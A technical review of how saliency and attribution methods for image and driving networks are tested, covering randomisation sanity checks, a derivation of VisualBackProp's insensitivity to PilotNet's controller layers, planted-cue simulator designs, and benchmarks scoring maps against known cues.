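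Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, report a related fault in guided backpropagation, whose maps stay almost the same when the user chooses a different class to explain. This is compatible with Yona and Greenfeld's two-target experiment, which compared separately trained networks. The early filters of such networks can differ, and guided backpropagation responds to early filters. Nie and Zhang changed only the explained output within one network. The fault may matter little for PilotNet, which has a single output. In a network that computes speed and steering from the same convolutional layers, guided backpropagation could give nearly the same map for both.

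Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in most variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output value back through the layers as relevance, which each unit divides among its inputs according to their contributions. A common variant counts only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so the pattern of relevance at the bottom layer is nearly the same whatever the pattern at the top. For example, two units might each pass two thirds of their relevance to the unit directly below and one third to its neighbour. After four layers, relevance that started entirely at the left unit is split 51 to 49 between left and right, and relevance that started entirely at the right unit is split 49 to 51.

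### Objections to randomising from the top

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and occlusion tests rank methods very differently. In each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants identified the influential patches better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The weight test ranked these methods in roughly the reverse order.

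They trace part of the gap to noise. If two maps are uncorrelated within a patch, their covariance σ_AB is zero, and the part of SSIM that depends on it shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}$$

Two maps of uniform noise between 0 and 1 have an expected SSIM of about 0.005, with the usual c₂ of 0.0009. Binder and colleagues prove that when patch means are fixed and covariances aren't negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get part of their good score for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Grad-CAM's low resolution has the opposite effect, according to *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

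The rest of their explanation concerns what survives when the random weights start at the top:

- If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map leaves the grass dark before and after.
- In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each block unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones.
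- Strong activations tend to stay influential under random weights. Compare a group of strong inputs to a neuron with a group at most 1/K as strong, and suppose the strong group pushes the neuron's value up. The probability that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is at most (1/π)·arctan(γ/K), where γ² is the number of weak inputs per strong one. For groups of equal size and K = 10, that is 3%.

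The last effect depends on how many weak inputs there are for each strong one. With a hundred, the same formula gives 25%, so a large area of faintly textured asphalt could fairly often outweigh a few bright lane markings.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network does. They object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change, and want the test to give only a yes or no. They also concede that blurring patches produces unnatural images and that another replacement would give different scores, so the occlusion ranking isn't a firm standard either. Their argument explains why a good map might change only moderately. It is a weaker defence of a map that stays the same for a different class, because that comparison involves no randomisation and the two outputs depend on different pixels.

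### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and the longer *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) tested them on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

The smooth version reduces noise in the maps by adding random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, which destroys the early features at once. Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse and left guided backpropagation almost unaffected, as Binder and colleagues' theorem would suggest. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains a small part of the differences.

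The efficient version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise after all weights have become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{100}p_i\log p_i$$

Here e is the trained network's map, ê is the random network's map, and p_i is the share of scores in bin i. If the trained map's scores are spread equally over four bins and the random map's equally over eight, q is 0.5. The noise method from the start of this section gets a q of about zero because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation did better on this measure than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

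But a histogram doesn't record where in the image the scores are. If randomisation moved the highlight from the lane line to the sky without changing the spread of scores, q would be zero, just as if the map had not changed. If randomisation gave every pixel the same score, q would be −1, even though the change shows that the map depends on the weights. Hedström and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one LRP variant sometimes scored slightly below random maps.

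Each test also received a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently it behaves under small and large disturbances. The efficient version scored highest in nine of 16 comparisons, the smooth version in seven and the original test in none. All the scores lie between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences are within the error margins. The output of every attribution method tested changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them pass if the result is treated as a yes or no.

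Recent papers claim less for the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but keeps rank correlation, which also rewards noise. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report a randomisation test alongside separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

### A derivation for VisualBackProp

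The following derivation, which is not an experiment, uses only VisualBackProp's definition to show why its map ignores PilotNet's fully connected layers.

Let θ_c be the weights of the five convolutional layers and θ_f those of the three fully connected layers. Let Ā_l be the average of the feature maps in convolutional layer l, after the ReLU. In these symbols, the procedure of Bojarski and colleagues is

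$$M_5=\bar A_5,\qquad M_l=\bar A_l\odot U(M_{l+1})\quad\text{for } l=4,\dots,1$$

⊙ is point-by-point multiplication, and U is the enlargement step, a fixed operation with all its weights set to 1.

Each Ā_l depends only on the image x and on θ_c, because activations flow forwards and the fully connected layers come later. M₅ therefore depends only on x and θ_c. If M_{l+1} does, so does M_l, and the same holds all the way down to the final map. The steering output is

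$$f(x)=h\big(A_5(x;\theta_c);\theta_f\big)$$

where A₅ stands for the feature maps of the fifth layer and h for the fully connected layers. Replacing θ_f by random numbers changes h and, apart from coincidences, the steering. It leaves every pixel of the map as it was.

If an engineer reverses the sign of the final layer's weights and bias, the car steers right wherever it used to steer left, but the VisualBackProp map stays the same. If the engineer sets the weights and bias to zero, the car drives straight regardless of what the camera sees. A faithful map would then be blank, but VisualBackProp still highlights the lane lines. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't justify this map, because the output no longer depends on those layers. The derivation also covers the ResNet version in *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* (2018), which takes its feature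 maps from the output of each block.

The order of randomisation therefore matters. If the engineer worked from the bottom up, starting with the first convolutional layer, the map would change immediately and VisualBackProp would appear to pass. The top-down order has the faults that Binder and colleagues describe, but it reveals that the method does not use the controller.

Even so, the highlighted objects may well be the ones PilotNet uses to steer. Bojarski and colleagues trained all the layers together, so training the network to steer also shaped the convolutional filters. Confirming that PilotNet uses these objects requires altering the image and checking whether the steering changes.

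### Adapting the tests to driving

A randomised classifier's accuracy falls to chance, which confirms that the randomisation worked, but a steering network has no such obvious check. The engineer should record its output over many frames, because a random network may give almost the same steering value for all of them. If it does, its gradients are tiny, and rescaling the saliency map for display magnifies whatever pattern is left.

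Models with continuous outputs can still be tested well, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) shows for a weather model similar to GraphCast. It randomises all the weights at once with five different seeds, then compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with each other, and both kinds with the input. These controls would help interpret the result for Safaei and colleagues' steering network, whose maps still correlated at 0.56 with the originals after full randomisation. If maps from different random networks also correlate at about 0.56, the trained network's map differs from a random network's no more than two random networks' maps differ from each other. A correlation of 0.9 between random networks would instead mean that training changes the map much more than a new set of random weights does.

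Randomisation tests on driving networks also need a control for road layout. With a fixed front camera, lane lines converge on roughly the same point in frame after frame, so saliency maps of different frames resemble each other whatever the method. Comparing the trained network's maps of unrelated frames shows how much similarity the layout alone produces. Subtracting the average map over all frames before each comparison would remove much of that similarity.

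In the label test, the engineer can shuffle commands between single frames or between whole clips. If the engineer shuffles single frames, a network that memorises the commands has probably learned to use sensor noise or other tiny differences between neighbouring frames. Giving each clip another clip's sequence of commands seems better, because the commands stay smooth and the network can recognise a street by its buildings, for example. However, straight roads weaken this test. If four clips in five are straight, 64% of all clips are straight ones that receive commands from a straight clip, which are close to correct. The clips should therefore contain mostly curves, in both directions.

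PilotNet's training data also includes artificially shifted images whose commands steer the car back to the centre of the lane. The engineer has to shuffle the commands after adding these images, because otherwise the corrections remain valid and the network can still learn lane keeping from them.

*Driving the Wrong Way* holds out entire driving logs from training when it tests what a planner's internal features encode, so that neighbouring frames don't appear in both the training and test sets. A saliency test needs the same precaution, and a thousand frames from ten clips should count as closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

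Many driving networks start from a backbone pretrained on ordinary photographs. Randomising all the weights destroys the backbone's general features as well as what the network learned about driving, so a method may pass even if its maps reflect only those general features. A more informative test compares the trained network with the pretrained one before any training on driving data, as in the espresso experiment. If the engineers froze the backbone while training the network to drive, VisualBackProp on that backbone gives identical maps before and after training.

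### Two tasks on the same frames

Yona and Greenfeld's two-target design would suit driving well, though nobody appears to have tried it there. The test could use frames in which a car approaches a junction with both a marked lane and a visible traffic light. One network would learn to estimate the car's sideways position in the lane, in metres, and another with the same architecture and starting weights would learn to tell whether the light is red or green. For the same frame, the lane network's saliency map should mark the lane lines or the kerb and the light network's map should mark the light, whereas an edge detector would return the same picture for both.

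The two labels must be independent, or each network can use the other's cues. For example, red lights go with brake lights ahead, so the light network might rely on those instead of the traffic light. A simulator can set the light at random on an otherwise empty road. With recorded frames, the engineer can choose equal numbers of red and green lights for each range of lane positions and leave out frames with traffic ahead. PilotNet receives only a section of the camera image, so the light must also fall inside that section and cover enough pixels to be recognisable. Before anyone examines their saliency maps, both networks should do well on clips that weren't used in training.

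A harder version trains a single network with shared convolutional layers and two sets of fully connected layers, one for lane position and one for the light. The derivation above shows that VisualBackProp must fail this version, and Nie and Zhang's results suggest that guided backpropagation would also do badly, even if it passed with separate networks. This setup is also closer to planners that compute speed and steering from the same features. Scoring how much of each map falls on the correct object goes beyond a randomisation test and requires scenes with a known cue.

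## How can a driving scene be built so that the right map is known?

To judge whether a saliency map is right about a network, an experimenter has to know what that network's output depends on. Driving researchers use "ground truth" both for this and for whatever makes a manoeuvre correct in the scene, such as the red light that obliges a car to stop. The two differ whenever a network does the right thing for the wrong reason.

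In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues make a similar distinction for Shapley values. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, and left body mass index out of its inputs. One version of the Shapley value still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with inputs the model does use, such as waist circumference, while a version that breaks these correlations gave it none. Chen and colleagues consider both versions useful, but to explain the model itself they recommend the second, which gives unused inputs no credit.

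### Labels that describe the scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, label the objects in recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore by their effect on the car that made the recording:

- An object is active if removing it from the last two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- It is dormant if it has no such effect now but could acquire one within half a second, through a single realistic change.
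- It is a distractor if neither is true.

In their example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car on the right. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant and the parked car is a distractor.

Scoring saliency maps against these labels can penalize a faithful map. Suppose a network ignores traffic lights, drives on whenever the road ahead is clear, and slows slightly for anyone near a crosswalk. A faithful map of its planned speed would highlight the pedestrian but not the traffic light, and both would count as errors against the labels. Chembu and colleagues prepared the labels carefully (a language model drafted them, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 drafts), but even careful labels of a scene don't show how a given network uses it.

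The benchmark's trajectory test examines the driving network more directly. It has 1,000 reference trajectories for altered versions of the scenes, such as one with the light turned red. A language model works out the new positions and speeds of other road users, and a software agent plots a path for the car and checks it for collisions and physical feasibility. Chembu and colleagues discarded 177 of 1,177 candidate trajectories because the car hit something or left the road. They then described the alteration to each driving model in words and measured the average distance between its trajectory and the reference. UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate model on the unaltered scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres when the prompt described an alteration. Some other models hardly changed their trajectories.

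The prompt mentions a red light, but the camera images still show a green one. If the trajectory doesn't change, the model may not depend on the light, or it may rely heavily on the light in the image and ignore the sentence in the prompt. To separate these cases, one has to change the light in the image.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe two networks of the same design that learn to drive by copying a human. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

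In this thought experiment, a network can predict braking well by copying the light. If a stop lasts three seconds, is recorded at ten frames a second, and the light is one frame behind the brake, the network gets 29 of the 30 braking frames right. It misses the first one and brakes for one extra frame at the end. When the same network drives the car, it never brakes, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

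The correct map of this network's braking marks the dashboard light. One that marks the pedestrian in the road would be plausible but unfaithful.

In some of their experiments, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action as a small symbol on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't, but played worse. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) added similar symbols in CARLA, drawing a red circle for braking and an arrow for steering along the top of each camera image. The arrow's thickness showed the throttle at the previous time step. Their own network's driving score on familiar routes fell from 62% to 45%, even though a training penalty discourages it from responding to anything but important objects.

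Bad driving is only indirect evidence that a network uses the icons, though. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a related failure, the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It notes that some researchers attribute such failures to the misleading cue, while one earlier paper attributes them to feedback, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. A test of saliency maps needs to determine which cause applies to its own network.

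### A recipe for a simulator

The following recipe combines steps from several of these experiments. The running example is a roadside panel that is either blue or orange, and the output to be explained is the planned speed.

1. **Choose a cue.** It should be something that the simulator can switch while everything else stays the same. Rendering each frame in both colours and recording which pixels differ gives the exact region of the cue, including any reflection on a wet road.
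2. **Tie the cue to the action, and untie everything else.** For each training clip, a coin toss decides the colour. In blue clips the recorded command is to slow to 3 m/s, and in orange clips it is to hold 8 m/s, whatever the traffic does.
3. **Train the network and test it on new clips.** A network that ignores the panel will choose the right speed in about half of them.
4. **Confirm by intervention that the network uses the cue.** Switch the panel and hold the rest of the scene fixed, then hold the panel fixed and change the rest.
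5. **Compute the saliency maps and score them against the cue's region.**

The coin toss comes from Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), who used it on bird photographs in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They keep each picture's true label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and add a mark, such as a watermark, that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 that is 50%, and the probability that such a classifier gets at least 90 of 100 test pictures right is less than one in a trillion. For driving, the 100 test examples should be separate clips.

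Zhou and colleagues also point out that a network can use the absence of a mark. If the panel appeared only in the clips where the car slows, the network could use the empty verge as a cue to keep going, and a correct map would then highlight the empty verge. A panel that is always present, in one of two colours, avoids most of this problem.

Unlike photographs, driving clips contain motion, which can reveal the command. If the network receives several frames or the current speed, it can infer that the command is to slow down because the car is already slowing, without using the panel. The training frames should therefore come from the moment before the car reacts, and both kinds of clip should start at the same speed.

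For step 4, a definition from Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, is useful. They call a driving policy π robust if

$$P\big(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t)\big)=P\big(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t')\big)$$

for all values s, t and t′. Here o is the camera image, S stands for the factors that ought to decide the action, T for all the others, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. In ordinary driving the traffic light belongs to S and a dashboard light to T. In the planted-cue test the panel takes the place of S, and traffic, weather and buildings make up T. If the equation holds, nothing but the panel affects the planned speed, and the experimenter only has to check that switching the panel does affect it.

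The equation will hold only approximately. The experimenter therefore first measures the noise floor, which is how much the planned speed varies when nothing relevant changes, for example by rendering the same scene twice. If the noise floor is 0.1 m/s, but switching the panel changes the planned speed by 4.8 m/s and altering the traffic changes it by 1.5 m/s, then the network uses both the panel and the traffic, and a correct map shouldn't assign all the saliency to the panel.

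### Which of several cues does a network adopt?

If the coin toss is fair and the test score is high, step 4 mostly checks for remaining problems. It matters far more when the experimenter keeps the normal driving task, as Gong and colleagues did. Their images still showed the road and everything the human drivers had reacted to, so a network could use the icons, the road or both.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied this competition with simple shapes on a black background. In training, colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly alone. They then showed the networks images in which the cues disagreed, such as a triangle in the colour that had gone with squares, and recorded which cue the answer followed. Three quite different architectures nearly always followed colour, and the order of preference varied little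 over ten random starts. When they removed colour as a cue, the networks preferred size.

Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that networks tend to prefer less noisy cues. Both points favour a large, brightly coloured panel over, say, a slight change in the spacing of lane markings. But coloured shapes on black are very different from a street, where brake lights and traffic signals are bright and coloured too.

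The cue's reliability also has a strong effect. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid photographs of ten kinds of object with textures, and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. They then tested the networks on pictures where texture and object disagreed:

| Texture matched the object in training | Answers that followed the texture | The same after one more pass through texture-rich training data |
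|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 83% |
| 50% | 56% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cue that is right three times out of four can therefore produce a network that follows it in most conflicts but not all, so the correct map for any single frame is unclear. The last column shows that an experimenter who fine-tunes the network after confirming the cue has to confirm it again.

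Skipping the confirmation has caused errors in published tests. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Its makers had assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures did well with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed informative objects at the centre and at the edge of each image. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge. A correct map could therefore leave the centre dark, but it would fail a test that assumed the network used all the informative objects.

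Zhang and colleagues conclude that designing the data isn't enough, and set the network's weights by hand. One of their networks has 17 layers and finds the dominant colour in an image by counting pixels, so they know exactly which pixels matter and that each matters equally. This gives a firmer reference than any trained network can. However, nobody will use such a network for driving. A method that works on it may also still fail on a trained network, so they treat only a method's failure on the hand-set network as conclusive.

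### A planner whose dependencies can be computed

A rule-based driving system offers similar certainty at a realistic scale, because it follows written rules instead of learned ones. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) uses Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a T-junction without traffic lights. The traffic simulator SUMO supplies the other cars and their actual paths over the next ten seconds, and this information goes straight into Autoware's planning modules.

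For each car n, Autoware plans twice, once on an empty road and once with only that car present. A plan covers five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, so it has K = 50 positions p. The car's relevance is the average distance between the two plans:

$$R_n=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert p_k^{\text{empty}}-p_k^{(n)}\big\rVert$$

In one scene, Autoware approaches the junction at 50 km/h and another car turns across its path. Autoware plans to slow down, and the relevance is 6.1 metres. In a second scene, the other car stops and gives way. The two plans coincide, so the relevance is zero, although this car is relevant according to the human labels in one dataset. Lusvarghi and colleagues computed such relevance values for 10,000 scenes.

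They add cars instead of removing them because a removal test can miss cars that matter. For example, Autoware waits to turn left while two cars approach, either of which alone would make it wait. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still coming, so a removal test would count both as irrelevant. Adding either car alone to an empty road makes Autoware stop. Chembu and colleagues' definition of an active object, read literally, would also miss both cars.

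Adding cars one at a time misses the opposite case, in which a car matters only because another vehicle is present. If a slow lorry is ahead and a car in the next lane prevents overtaking, removing that car would let the planner overtake. On an otherwise empty road, however, the car changes nothing, so its relevance is zero. The T-junction has one lane in each direction, which rules out this particular case, and Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the influence of objects on one another to future work. The difference between adding and removing cars still affects how maps score against these values. Occlusion correctly shows that removing either of the two approaching cars has no effect, but it would fail against this reference.

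Occlusion and Shapley values can be tested on Autoware directly, since they only require rerunning the planner. Gradient methods and attention require a network, and one trained to imitate Autoware may reproduce its plans from different cues. The same applies to PlanT 2.0, which learned from a rule-based expert, PDM-Lite. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe PDM-Lite as setting its speed from the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. The expert's rules can be inspected, but finding out which cues PlanT uses requires interventions on PlanT itself.

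### Scoring a map against the cue

Let sᵢ be the score of pixel i, D the number of pixels in the image, and C the set of pixels that belong to the cue. The share of attribution on the cue is

$$A(C)=\frac{\sum_{i\in C}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues use this score, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses a similar one called relevance mass accuracy. If the network uses only the cue, A(C) should be close to 1.

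A camera image of 320 by 180 pixels, the size that Gong and colleagues used, has 57,600 pixels. A panel of 48 by 24 pixels has 1,152, or 2% of the image. Suppose the saliency scores add up to 1,000 across the image and 300 within the panel. The panel then has 30% of the attribution, which is 15 times its share of the area. A map of random scores would give it about 2%, so the method does clearly better than chance. But if the interventions showed that the network uses only the panel, 70% of the attribution is in the wrong place.

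The ratio depends heavily on the size of the cue. A cue that fills 40% of the image can have a ratio of at most 2.5, while this panel's ratio could reach 50. A report should therefore show the cue's share of the saliency and its area side by side.

Three other scores use only the order of the pixels. A top-ranked hit means that the highest-scoring pixel lies on the cue. For precision and recall, the experimenter selects a set F of the highest-scoring pixels:

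$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap C|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap C|}{|C|}$$

If F contains the top 2,304 pixels, and 922 of them lie on the panel, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. Selecting the whole image would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 2%, so neither means much alone. Precision and recall are equal when F has as many pixels as the cue. Zhang and colleagues use soft versions of both measures, which need no cut-off. For a cue with a sharp outline, soft precision equals the share of attribution. Soft recall is the average score on the cue after scaling the map so that its largest score is 1, which gives 300/1,152, or 26%, for the panel.

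A bright panel has sharp edges, and some methods mark sharp edges whatever the network does. The experimenter should therefore compute the same scores for a second network trained on the same panels, but with colours unrelated to the commands. If the second network's maps put 25% of the attribution on the panel, the first network's 30% is hardly evidence that the method has detected the cue.

Low recall needs a separate check, because a network may use only one corner of the panel. Recolouring one part at a time and measuring the planned speed would show which pixels the network uses, and C should then include only those pixels.

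## How do saliency methods score against a known cue?

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested fifteen variants of common attribution methods on networks whose rules they had chosen. Each image in their benchmark, SMERF, is 64 by 64 pixels and has up to three white objects in random places on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box 10 pixels wide and a small box 4 pixels wide. There are 12 kinds of image, from an empty one to one with a letter and both boxes. Kim and colleagues labelled the images by seven rules and trained a network on each.

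Two of the rules depend on a single object. In one, the label is 1 if the large box is present, and in the other, the letter determines the label. The remaining five rules combine objects. For example, when the large box is present, the label is 1 if the small box is also present and 0 if it isn't. The letter determines the label only when the large box is absent. A driving network might learn a rule of the same form, basing its speed on the gap to the car ahead when there is one, and on the speed-limit sign only when the road is open.

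Each network got 90% to 100% of new images of every kind right. Many of these kinds differ by only one object, so a network following some other rule would have failed on at least one of them. The experimenter therefore knows which objects a correct map should mark. A method succeeds on an image if more than half of its attribution falls on those objects.

### Simple rules and combined rules

With the single-object rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and its close relative DeconvNet did not. Even the better methods shifted attribution to irrelevant objects when these appeared in the image. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, succeeded on every kind of image under both rules.

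The combined rules were much harder. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged just above one half, and Grad-CAM fell further. Apart from one LRP variant on one rule, no method succeeded on every kind of image. Larger networks (AlexNet and VGG16) showed the same decline.

Under the example rule above, thirteen of the fifteen variants had their lowest score on an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The boxes make the network output 0 whatever the letter is, yet most variants gave the letter more attribution than the box.

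The letter arguably deserves some credit, because it would decide the output if the large box were gone, and Shapley values do give it some. Suppose the network outputs 1 for the letter alone, 0 for any image with the large box but no small one, and 0.5 for an empty image. The Shapley value is then −0.75 for the box and +0.25 for the letter, so an exact calculation puts 75% of the attribution on the box and passes the test easily. The choice of definition therefore doesn't explain why some methods failed.

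### The background changes the ranking

Methods that multiply by the input, including integrated gradients with a black baseline, have an advantage on a black background because black pixels always score zero. If the large box is the only object in the image, such a method puts 100% of its attribution on the box even when the network's weights are random. If both boxes are present, using the image itself as the saliency map puts 86% of the attribution on the large box, which contains 100 of the 116 white pixels. Part of these methods' lead over the plain gradient therefore does not depend on the network.

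Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Every method then scored far below one half on its worst kind of image, even with the simple rules. They regard the scores on black backgrounds as a rough, optimistic upper bound for realistic scenes.

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, isolated the effect of the background better by keeping the objects identical. They placed two artificial lesions, each 10 pixels across, on either Perlin noise (a smooth, cloud-like random pattern) or slices from real brain scans. They trained one network per background to detect whether an image contained lesions, reaching 98% accuracy on the noise and 94% on the scans.

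The plain gradient scored comparatively well on both backgrounds, brain scans and noise. A basic form of LRP did well on the scans but worse on the noise, and PatternNet did better on the noise. Guided backpropagation mostly reproduced the background. The gradient and LRP also marked lesions on images that had none, mainly on the brain scans.

The gradient was among the worst methods in SMERF and among the best on the lesion images. The two tests use different scores, so comparing them directly is risky, but the lesions change the brightness of a textured background instead of appearing white on black, which removes the advantage of multiplying by the input. A driving benchmark set on an empty simulated motorway might likewise favour a different method from one set on a crowded street.

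Budding and colleagues also found that nearly every method looked good on a popular score, the area under the ROC curve. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen lesion pixel ranks above a randomly chosen background pixel. The lesions cover about 157 of 26,880 pixels. If 5% of the background outranks them, the area under the curve is still 0.95, but a selection of top-ranked pixels large enough to include all the lesions is about 90% background. The same problem arises with a distant pedestrian or traffic light, which also covers few pixels in a camera image.

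### Do newer tests and methods do better?

A cue that stands out can get a high score even if the network doesn't use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They used integrated gradients, two forms of LRP and two other methods to compute saliency maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

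The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. The probability that they rated a dog picture as more dog-like than a cat picture fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. Yet their maps hardly differed from those of the second group, for which the watermark carried no information. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average attribution per pixel, and the same area without the watermark received about the average. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, and the difference between the first and second groups explained at most 3%.

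Some of the attribution in the other groups may be correct. Networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when one appeared, so their output must depend on it somewhat. Networks in the second group may have had to process the watermark to cancel it out. But the watermark barely affected the second group's accuracy, so near-identical scores for the first two groups are hard to defend as faithful. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, and retrained the networks. With one form of LRP and with Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients), the watermarked area then scored lower than the same area without a watermark, although the pictures looked the same to a person as before.

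This agrees with *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), an earlier benchmark in which popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. Planting a cue at several strengths would be a stronger test than the 80/20 split. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes such a design for methods that score concepts instead of pixels, with a coloured block added to 0% to 100% of the training images.

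Some newer methods improve on older ones, though the evidence is less direct. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed small coloured shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were equally common for all shapes, so networks had to use the shape to predict the label, which they did with about 99% accuracy. The researchers used these images to choose a score that doesn't require knowing the correct map, and their method, RefineCAM, beat existing methods on that score. RefineCAM multiplies the sharp but noisy maps of early layers by the coarse maps of later layers. VisualBackProp does something similar, but RefineCAM starts from maps that depend on the output being explained.

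Rankings may also change with the network's design. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. Part of the comparison scored how well the maps located the labelled object. The network may not rely on that object, so this part measures plausibility. The finding is still a reason not to apply SMERF's ranking to a transformer planner.

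*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement on driving scenes with each object's role fixed in advance. Its score identifies objects that a planner relies on but that can't physically affect the car, such as something beside the road. It reaches an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next-best method that needs no retraining. The score multiplies the change in the plan when an object is removed by a measure of the object's physical irrelevance, which comes from the scene's geometry. This second factor accounts for the improvement, because the planner relied about equally on the car ahead and the roadside object. A faithful saliency map should mark both, so CADET's higher F1 is not evidence of a better saliency method.

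### Cues the examiner doesn't know about

In all these tests, the experimenter knows where to look, but an engineer inspecting a finished network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They made networks rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to the class matched with that cue. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10% for every cue.

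For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the maps had these similarities (SSIM, where 1 means identical):

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, on an image with the tag, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignores the tag, on the same image, against the same tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
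| Both networks, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A network that ignores the tag (second row) produces a map nearly as close to the tag-only map as a network that uses it (first row). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A bright tag in either map would therefore give an engineer little evidence of whether the network used the tag.

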